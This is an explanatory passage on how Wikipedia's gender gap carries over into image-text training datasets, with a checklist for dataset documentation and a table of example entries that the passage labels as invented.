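New articles also need readers before their titles can enter MetaCLIP's English concept list. *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that a study of two feminist campaigns found content about women remained harder to find. In *Visibility layers*, Beytía and Wagner (2022) explain why by distinguishing between the choice of subjects, the writing of articles and the links between them. A campaign can add a biography that no other article links to, so adding links is an easy way to make new articles more useful to readers, and possibly to dataset builders.

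Volunteers must also keep defending new biographies against deletion, as Huq and Ciampaglia note. In April 2017, 41% of the biographies that editors nominated for deletion were about women, according to Numlock's *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*.

### What the documentation should state

Users need to know what a dataset lacks before they can choose a remedy. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 datasets and tests, including WIT. All 16 identified their sources and mentioned an intended use or audience, but none specified that use or audience in a form that others could check. Only six mentioned data that would help an outsider trace the material, such as web addresses, language tags or countries.

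Their short checklist covers who produced the content, whom it should serve, who labelled it, which local conventions it follows, how scoring treats alternative answers, and what source data is available. A dataset from Wikipedia also needs dates and licences, because articles change and each picture has its own terms. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 100,000 Commons pictures from articles in 12 language editions, with the number from each |
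| Dates | Article text from 1 March 2026; pictures downloaded 3–9 March; half of the photographs taken since 2012 |
| Licences | 60% CC BY-SA, 25% CC BY, 15% public domain or CC0, with a separate table of terms for each file |
| Removed material | Number of pictures that each filter removed, by region and language |
| Labels | Countries from Wikidata, with error rates from 100 hand-checked pictures per region |
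| Known gaps | Region A has 2% of located pictures and 18% of world population; 30% of pictures have no known place |
| Intended use | Training caption models in 12 languages; not tested on household objects |

A developer planning an app for Region A could see from this that the dataset needs more pictures to be suitable, which a general warning about bias wouldn't reveal. The entry on known gaps should also list what the team didn't measure, such as disability.
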